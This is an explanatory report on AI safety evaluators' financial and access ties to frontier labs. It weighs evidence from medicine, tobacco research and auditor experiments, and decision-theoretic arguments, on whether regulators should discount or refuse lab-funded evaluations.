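# Why regulators may refuse evidence from evaluators funded by AI companies, and how funding bans are designed

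## Who produces the evidence on frontier AI, and who pays for it?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a lab releases a new model, somebody tests whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. The lab does much of this testing itself. Evaluators do the rest. They are organisations or people outside the lab who test its models or review its safety practices. Some evaluators take money or free computing from the labs they judge, and they generally need the lab's permission to access a model before its release.

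A regulator that relies on this evidence has to decide how to treat its producers' ties to the AI industry. One option is a funding ban, under which the regulator refuses evidence from an organisation that has any of a list of specified ties. Whether a ban is a good idea depends heavily on what the evidence consists of and who else could supply it.

### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model or its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages. In a capability assessment, testers check whether the model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it does, the lab adds safeguards, and a mitigation assessment then checks whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Labs usually summarize the results in a system card, a document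 released alongside the model.

A test may be an ordinary set of questions about laboratory protocols, or a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden string of text. The scores are hard to interpret. A model that answers questions about pathogens well may be able to help build a weapon, or may just know a lot of microbiology. A test can be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that a dangerous model fails it. The Forum lists all of these as problems a reviewer should look for. Because they are matters of judgement, a tester's interests can influence a result without anyone falsifying a number.

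Outside evaluators also do different kinds of work, so a regulator who reads that outsiders "assessed" a model should want to know what they did. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three arrangements. For GPT-5, outside organisations applied their own methods to early versions of the model. The nonprofit METR, for instance, measured how long a task the model could complete on its own. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI ran the worst-case experiments itself and invited outsiders to review the methods and results, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. In the third arrangement, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey, which OpenAI uses in its own assessment.

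### Three routes to the regulator

Regulators use evaluations to decide whether a lab has followed the law and its own published safety framework, whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and, where they have the power, whether to delay its release. The evidence can reach them in three ways.

The lab can submit the evidence itself, and its submission may include both internal tests and work by outsiders it chose. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law on frontier AI, will produce evidence of the second kind. It requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The lab chooses and hires the outsider who signs the audit.

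Alternatively, the regulator can appoint experts, either its own staff or contractors. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them, describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This route reduces the influence of lab money but may not remove it, because government bodies draw on the same small pool of experts as everyone else. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, writes that CAISI, the British institute and the EU's AI Office need to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular.

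Finally, outsiders can volunteer evidence. A university group may publish a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method), or a nonprofit may send a regulator its findings unasked. Regulators also get results from public leaderboards and technical reports, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Volunteers can test a released model without the lab's permission, but can seldom do so with an unreleased one. Their funding may come from any source.

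A funding ban is aimed at evidence offered as independent, which can come by any of the three routes. It probably could not sensibly cover the lab's own test results, because the lab holds the data, the logs and the model, and nobody mistakes its submission for a neutral one.

Governments want more evidence on frontier AI. Nine countries and the European Union called third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But safety testing still depends on companies choosing to work with outsiders, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control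 what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

### A map of the funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is the most direct attempt to determine how much of the evidence comes from outside the AI companies and who pays for it. The researchers took 75 public system cards for frontier models, listed every evaluation they cited, and traced each one to its evaluator and then to that evaluator's funders.

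One study mapped 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal and roughly 166 came from outside. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in the cards of several developers. In some cases, a developer had funded an evaluator that helped to evaluate it. A small set of philanthropies, companies and governments repeatedly funded the evaluators, and this funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

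That last comparison is weak because hardly any field distributes money at random. Donors specialise, and good organisations attract repeat grants. Concentration also doesn't measure lab influence, since government grants add to it just as corporate grants do. The overlap between evaluators matters more for a funding ban. If a handful of organisations appear in several labs' cards, disqualifying one of them removes evidence about several labs' models.

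The 68% describes only the evidence that labs chose to cite, so an unflattering outside study that no lab put in a system card would not be among the 519. The count also gives a short quiz the same weight as a month of expert testing. The line between inside and outside is not always sharp, because a lab can run a test that somebody else designed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points to this blurred boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it.

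The funding map's largest limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. One tie that stayed hidden for a time was OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and that the facts came out only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. A funding map drawn a week earlier would have missed this tie. The researchers' map therefore probably understates how many evaluators have ties to labs, by an unknown amount.

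### The ties

A tie is any relationship that could give an evaluator a reason to please a lab. A conflict of interest exists when a tie could affect a judgement, whether or not it does. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict therefore does not accuse anyone of distorting a result.

A grant pays for work that the recipient proposes or carries out for its own purposes, without providing a service to the funder. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, reported more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients for work on subjects including biosecurity and cybersecurity (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 2025).

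Fees pay evaluators for a particular job. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on what the assessor finds. This condition removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors may still want to please OpenAI so that it hires them again.

Compute credits are free or discounted computing or model use. Labs charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. A large evaluation can use a great many tokens, so free ones can save a small nonprofit a significant amount of money. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, can accept such credits under its *Independence and Transparency Policy* if it discloses them in the research that used them. Credits are difficult to address in a funding ban because, as Fortune (2026) reported, labs are expected under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose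 AI to give external evaluators free access to the riskiest models.

Equity means shares in a company, whose value rises and falls with how well the company does. Epoch AI says on its *Support us* page that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. Transluce, as an organisation, holds no equity in AI developers.

In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture agreed that Accenture staff would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is also paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

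Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and a ban that lists only financial ties would leave that reason in place. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which METR used to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose this and did so at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust. Older arrangements gave outsiders less. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published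 in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access to an OpenAI model before release.

Evaluators can also receive indirect funding, which reaches them through a donor or foundation whose wealth or staff come from a lab. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, so whether it counts as lab-funded depends on how a rule defines the term.

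### What can be done about a conflict

The mildest response is disclosure, in which the evaluator reports the tie and leaves readers to judge whether it matters. Transluce's disclosure policy is fairly demanding. When it publishes findings on a system, it states whether it has received money from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of either. Including competitors is sensible because an evaluator with donors at one lab might have a reason to be hard on another.

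Recusal takes a person with a conflict of interest off a job and leaves it to other staff. Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems, and it counts the holdings of spouses and dependents. Recusal works well when a researcher owns shares, but it cannot work when the whole organisation has the conflict. If a third of the budget comes from one group of donors, every colleague who might step in is paid from that budget.

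Whoever receives the evidence decides whether to discount or refuse it. A regulator can discount a study from a source with a conflict of interest by accepting it but giving it less weight, perhaps asking for a second study before acting on it. Refusing the study means not considering it at all, however good it is. A funding ban is a rule, written in advance, to refuse such studies, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work or the honesty of the people who did it.

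Rules also differ in whether they apply to people, single studies or organisations. A rule about people, such as Transluce's recusal policy, depends on who did the work. A rule about single studies depends on who paid for the study and on what terms. METR's list of its own model reports, on the page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, helps in applying such a rule because it marks which reports METR produced in partnership with the developer. A rule about organisations depends on all of the evaluator's ties, including those outside the study. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the labs from the AI Evaluator Forum, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, calls for a rule of this kind. It says that no lab should own or govern an evaluator that works inside it, and that the evaluator should have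 no other significant commercial business with the labs and take no reward that depends on its findings.

The same evaluator can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a nonprofit evaluates a model for free, using staff who own no shares, in the same year that it does a large paid job for the model's developer. A rule about individuals or about single studies would allow the free study. A funding ban, which is a rule about organisations, would exclude it and everything else the nonprofit submits for as long as the paid job counts as a funding tie.

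## Does a funder's interest change what studies find?

A financial tie alone doesn't show whether it changed a study's result, so researchers collect many studies on similar topics, sort them by who paid, and compare the groups' findings. They are looking for a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor. Most of this work comes from medicine, because trial reports usually declare their funding and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to compare.

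### Drug and device trials

In 2017, Lundh and four colleagues reviewed much of this literature in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They included 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

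Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report efficacy results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. That is a substantial skew, but even if sponsorship caused all of it, nearly four in five of the favourable sponsored results would have been favourable anyway.

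Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, which gave a ratio of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. They describe the harms results as similar in the two groups, but an interval that wide is compatible with a large bias or with none. This uncertainty limits the review's usefulness for AI, because safety evaluations look for harms.

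The team also checked whether sponsored studies used worse methods, and on the standard measures they mostly did not. Sponsored and other studies had similar risks of bias from how they randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up and selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83, from six papers). A reviewer who graded only the methods would therefore have missed whatever produced the difference.

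Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These are highly cited trials, though, and successful trials probably attract more citations than failed ones.

### Do sponsors simply back better drugs?

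A drug company knows a lot about its own products and has little reason to pay for a trial when it expects the drug to fail. If companies mostly test drugs that work, sponsored trials will report better results than other trials even without bias. It is hard to rule this out by comparing trials of different drugs.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided the problem by comparing trials in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. For example, several trials compared Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind and randomised, and used the same standard outcomes.

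Across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 73% more likely to be the most effective one in its trial. Oostrom found similar effects after controlling for time since approval, to check whether the gap arose because sponsors ran their trials early in a drug's life, when a lucky result might later fade.

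The objection about better drugs was partly right. Companies do test more effective drugs, and they also choose weaker drugs for comparison, so a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials mixes the effects of these choices with bias. The 49% is the difference that remains after Oostrom holds the drugs constant.

Most of that remainder arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. The trials looked similar in length, dosage, size and patients, although sponsors may have made design choices that are not recorded in the data. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials that had been registered in advance. Other transparency rules changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

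### Reviews of passive smoking

The association can be much stronger when researchers have to interpret a whole literature. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews of whether other people's smoke harms health. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 29 concluded that it does not. Of the 75 by other authors, 10 did. Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and only the tobacco affiliation predicted a conclusion of no harm. (Some medical journals now refuse tobacco-funded research altogether.)

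Sweeteners offer a smaller example. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found that three of four reviews sponsored by the artificial sweetener industry reported favourable effects on weight, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. The two groups had similar, mostly high risks of bias. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably, but its direction fits the tobacco case.

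A review involves more discretion than a trial, because the reviewers decide which studies to trust and how to weigh them. That may explain why the tobacco gap is so much larger than the one in the Cochrane review. The same discretion is a reason to worry about AI, where someone has to judge from ambiguous test scores whether a model is safe enough.

Barnes and Bero's study design cannot establish that tobacco money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. The literature is skewed either way, so the distinction hardly matters to someone reading the 106 reviews, but it matters more for a funding ban. A ban protects the judgement of the remaining evaluators if money changes minds. If companies instead pick people who already agree with them, those people would hold the same views without the money, and a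 ban would mainly stop companies from amplifying those views.

### How bias enters without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes choices that let companies tilt a body of research without anyone inventing data. Its examples come mostly from social media and older industries. The same choices arise in AI testing, but most of the AI examples below are inferences from how evaluations work, not documented cases.

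Bias can begin with the choice of question. Coca-Cola funded extensive research on the link between obesity and inactivity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. The equivalent in social media research is to study what users do rather than how the platform works. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for this in 295 papers from leading journals. Of these, 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed it. Papers with such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This pattern may have arisen without the companies redirecting anyone, because they also hold the data and some topics are easier to study with their help.

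It is easier to ask what an AI model can do than to ask the awkward question of whether the company would notice and act if something went wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessments concentrate on the model, with no known explicit third-party assessment of a frontier lab's safety culture. Lab funding is only one possible reason, since models are also easier to test than cultures, and outsiders can't study a company's culture without its permission.

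The choice of comparator can also change a result. A drug looks better when tested against a weak rival, and an AI model looks less dangerous when compared with a strong one. Testers often want to know how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, which depends on what the novice would otherwise have. The model may add a great deal if the alternative is a library card, but little if it is a search engine and last year's model. Both comparisons are defensible, but a lab that always used its previous model as the baseline could report a small increase in risk each time while the total risk grew large.

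The choice of how to measure results leaves similar room for a funder's interest to affect findings. Meta researchers accepted a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.1) in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. Researchers working with Meta on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard when they looked for harms. They found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of things they had tested. Such corrections are good practice, but they become a problem when researchers apply them to harms and not to benefits. In an AI evaluation, if a model finds the hidden string in one of ten attempts at a hacking exercise, the tester can score that as a 10% success rate or as a demonstrated ability to break in.

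The most important choice in AI testing is probably when to stop. Testers can draw out more of a model's capability by rephrasing the task, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or giving the model extra training, so its score depends on how hard they try. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that testers did not find a way to get it to.

This makes the incentives in AI safety testing different from those in a drug trial. A drug company needs its trial to show that the drug works, which takes effort. A lab testing for dangerous capabilities would usually prefer to find nothing, and testers can find nothing by giving up early, even if they don't mean to. A tester who expects a low score and gets one has little reason to spend another week on it, whereas a surprisingly high score is likely to be checked for mistakes. Testers who hope for more work from the lab will be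 more tempted to leave a low score alone.

Selective publication can also distort the evidence. Facebook employees published a study of an intervention that appeared to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their co-authors know of no published Facebook research on interventions that failed. Readers cannot tell how many interventions the company tried before one appeared to work. The same problem can arise when a lab chooses which evaluations go into a system card, or when an evaluator quietly drops a project after a dispute with a client.

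The last choice is how to word the findings. If a model helps novices with three of ten steps in a dangerous procedure, one report might call this "limited assistance" and another "early signs of meaningful assistance". A busy official may read only that sentence. Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies, which suggests that this problem does occur in medicine.

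A funder can also skew the evidence without influencing any of these choices. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods already tend to give answers the company likes, and then doesn't interfere with their work. For example, if five evaluators differ only in how persistently they probe a model, and a lab keeps rehiring the two that finish quickly and raise few alarms, the published evidence becomes more reassuring although no evaluator has changed its practice. Checking each evaluator's honesty would not reveal the bias.

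### Experiments with auditors

Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, much as labs choose and pay many of their evaluators. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

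The difference is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). When the auditors made their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but could have been chance. However, the manipulation was very weak, because the auditors only read that they worked for one side or the other, and no real client stood to gain. They also had reason to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

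A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they try. The researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's valuation. The experts valued it at $14 million, while the sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

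The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for more business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the sums were only a few dollars. Still, even agents on a flat fee were biased towards their clients, so OpenAI's policy of not tying payment to findings may leave a good deal of bias.

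In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, and how well they knew the client made no significant difference. If taking someone's side alone can shift a person's judgement, a ban on lab money will leave some bias in place. An unpaid evaluator who works alongside a lab's staff for months might still come to share their views.

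Moore and colleagues acknowledge that two of their three experiments used people playing made-up roles, and that none of the participants risked punishment for a misleading report. Real auditors can face lawsuits and lose their reputations. There is also some evidence from real auditors. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, researchers changed how pollution auditors got their work and pay, and the auditors' reports became more accurate.

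### What researchers know about AI

Research on industry influence in AI mostly measures how close the field is to the companies. It provides much less evidence about whether that closeness changes findings. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), an early example, compared Big Tech's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's and argued that in both cases the money helped companies look responsible, influence research questions and find receptive academics. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point received Big Tech funding or worked for Big Tech. Those figures give a job from long ago the same weight as a current grant.

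Later work has similar limits. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares funded papers with others on how often they are cited, how insular they are and how much they favour recent work, but not on what they conclude. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to an article on AI policy that did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) studies research on language processing, but takes its evidence that conflicts skew findings from medicine and nutrition. That evidence includes a report that nutrition studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding.

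*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, is the broadest recent study. It lists 27 mechanisms that can lead a regulator to serve the industry it oversees, including lobbying, jobs for former officials, and research funding. The team then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. Of the articles, 25 came from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around major AI policy events.

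Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so the categories leave a lot to the labeller's judgement. The results also depended on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot establish whether any of the mechanisms changed what regulators did. Their study is good evidence that journalists often report attempts by AI companies to influence policy, but it did not test whether lab money changes the results of evaluations.

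The closest thing to such a test is *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, which pools studies of AI systems that look for broken bones in medical images and separates those with industry funding from those without. In the four industry-funded studies, the systems caught 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in the 11 others. They correctly cleared 86% of the images without fractures, compared with 90% in the others. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the results show no sign of a funding effect. However, a comparison with only four industry-funded studies could easily miss one, and these products are very different from frontier models.

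No known published study compares funded and unfunded evaluations of the same frontier model. Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method by taking a benchmark that several organisations have run on one model and checking whether the score varies with who ran it. Some of the data already exists. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) maps which social impacts AI evaluations cover, and its sources include 248 published after a model's release. In 20 of those, a developer reports results for its own model and for its competitors' models. Anyone could use these 20 to check whether models score better in their own developer's tests than in a competitor's.

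Such a test would have to account for funding that public records miss. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors who handled social media papers, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If AI evaluators' records are nearly as incomplete, many evaluations classed as unfunded would actually have lab funding, and the comparison would understate any effect.

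The researchers would also need to know which result each lab wanted. A lab may want a high score on a coding benchmark that it can advertise and a low one on a test of hacking ability, even though the two draw on similar skills. Some labs may gain from sounding alarmed. Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that AI leaders stress AI's dangers to present themselves as the only people who can manage them.

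Differences in access would also complicate a comparison of funded and unfunded evaluators. Evaluators with close ties to a lab may get earlier versions of a model, fewer restrictions and more help from the lab's engineers, which all make it easier to find dangerous capabilities. Funded evaluators could therefore report more danger than unfunded ones even if the money had made them more lenient.

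## Why refuse evidence instead of giving it less weight?

A regulator may suspect that lab-funded evaluations are biased without knowing how large the bias is. Reading them but trusting them less seems better than refusing them, because a flawed report may contain something useful and the regulator can always give it very little weight. So those who favour refusal bear the burden of proof.

### The case for reading everything

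In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 article, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024).

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the value of free evidence with a bet. One urn holds only black marbles and another only white ones, and a coin toss decides which urn a marble will come from. The bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so it is worth 1 on average. Someone who first learns which urn will be used can bet only if it is the black one, which raises the average to 1.5. If the information were useless, they could ignore it and still average 1.

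This holds even if the source is dishonest. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines a stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on which horse will win. The stranger may be lying, but the listener learns only what the stranger said and can decide what to infer from it. David Blackwell's related theorem on comparing sources of information supports the same conclusion. A regulator that sees both an independent evaluation and a lab-funded one has at least as much information as one that sees only the independent evaluation, so it should expect to decide at least as well.

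A biased expert's advice may lead to more precise decisions than the decision-maker's own investigation. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) shows in a theoretical model that this can happen even when the expert is no better at investigating.

A lab or its evaluator might hide bad results. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it, and suggests that the same kind of model could describe regulatory decisions. A sceptical buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable. The salesman then does best to reveal everything, because even a mediocre result looks better than what the buyer would assume if it were missing.

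Milgrom's model has another equilibrium, in which the buyer decides to ignore the salesman, so the salesman reports nothing informative. Milgrom thought this unreasonable because a real buyer would not ignore precise information that mattered to the purchase. A regulator that adopts a funding ban also decides to ignore evidence, in this case from company-funded evaluators, but it can bind itself to that decision by law.

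This result depends on the buyer knowing when the salesman is concealing something. A regulator often won't know how many tests a lab ran. It also has limited time to review the results. In Milgrom's model, when the buyer can take in only some of the results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker can rely on interested parties, but an unsophisticated one generally can't unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

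A regulator can apply some of this scepticism without banning anyone. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a lab can't secure a pass by withholding information. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* says you should think better of a car after seeing an advert for it only if you would have thought worse of the car had the company not shown you one. By the same reasoning, a regulator that gains confidence from every pass given by a funded evaluator should lose some when a lab submits no pass.

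### An example with numbers

Suppose that 20% of the models that reach a regulator are unsafe, and that the regulator approves a model only if the probability that it is unsafe, given its evaluation, is below 5%. An independent evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. An evaluator with a conflict of interest passes 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. These figures are invented to compare the rules.

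| Evaluator | Passes if safe | Passes if unsafe | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Conflicted | 98% | 60% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Equally likely to be either | 96.5% | 35% | 8.3% | 82% |

An example with 1,000 models, 800 safe and 200 unsafe, shows where the risks come from. The independent evaluator passes 760 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones, so 2.6% of the 780 models it passes are unsafe. The conflicted evaluator passes 784 safe models and 120 unsafe ones, so 13.3% of the 904 models it passes are unsafe.

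In the last row, the regulator can't tell which kind of evaluator it has and thinks the two are equally likely. A pass then leaves a risk of 8.3%, which is too high. The regulator would have to be about 80% sure that the evaluator was strict for a pass to bring the risk below 5%. This is unfair to a strict evaluator that takes lab money, because its passes count for less than they should.

Only a pass from an evaluator known to be independent meets the limit. But this doesn't yet favour refusal, because a regulator that read a pass from a conflicted evaluator and discounted it correctly would also withhold approval. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, evidence is worth something only if some possible result would change the decision. When the conflicted evaluator's report is the only one available, neither a pass nor a fail would change the decision, so the regulator gains nothing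 by reading it.

Small changes to the assumptions reverse this conclusion. If only one model in 15 were unsafe, a pass from the conflicted evaluator would cut the risk from 6.7% to 4.2%, and a regulator that refused to read it would hold back a model it ought to approve. The conclusion also reverses if the conflicted evaluator is only a little lenient. If it passed 20% of unsafe models, twice the independent evaluator's rate, its pass would leave a risk of 4.9%. So the case for ignoring the pass depends on how large the bias is, which the regulator doesn't know.

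### When nobody knows the size of the bias

*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a formal statistical version of this problem, which is how to combine a randomised experiment with observational studies that may be biased. The experiment corresponds roughly to an independent evaluation, and the observational studies to lab-funded ones.

Suppose two teams measure how much a model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task. The independent team has a small sample and a standard error of 4 percentage points. The company-funded team has more money and a standard error of 2 points. The best way to combine their results is to weight each by 1/(s² + b²), where s is the standard error and b is the typical size of the bias, which is zero for the independent team. If the funded team is also unbiased, its result gets 80% of the weight.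 If its bias is typically around 4 points, its result gets 44%, and if around 20 points, 4%. As b grows without limit, this weight falls to zero, so for a regulator that knows nothing about the size of the bias, giving the funded evidence less weight amounts to refusing it.

The formula also assumes that biases cancel out on average, which is implausible when the funders all want the same answer. Wu and colleagues show that if the average bias is unknown and the analyst tries to estimate it from the studies themselves, the biased studies no longer move the final estimate but still shrink the reported uncertainty. A regulator who analyzed a dozen lab-funded evaluations this way could become more confident without having learned anything.

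The same problem affects the numerical example. If four conflicted evaluators passed a model and made their mistakes independently, the risk would fall to 3.4%, well below the limit. But evaluators that hope for work from the same lab may be lenient about the same things, in which case four passes provide little more evidence than one.

This is a good argument against adding up funded studies, but a weaker one for ignoring them, because it makes the extreme assumption that we know nothing about the size of the funding effect. The medical evidence on sponsorship gives some idea of how large that effect can be, even if it transfers poorly to AI. *RCTs versus Observational Research* also objects that the original zero-weight argument focuses on the main weakness of observational studies and ignores the main weakness of experiments, which is that their results may not hold elsewhere. Once the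 model includes both weaknesses, the case for experiments is much less one-sided. Likewise, an independent evaluator may have tested an earlier version of the AI model or had too little time with it, so its b isn't really zero.

Wu and colleagues propose measuring the bias with calibration studies, which apply the same methods to cases where the true effect is already known, usually to be zero. When it is zero, any effect the study finds must be due to bias or chance. A regulator could similarly test evaluators on models whose dangerous abilities it already knew. Given 20 unsafe models, the independent evaluator in the example would pass about two and the conflicted one about 12, which is a large enough difference to detect.

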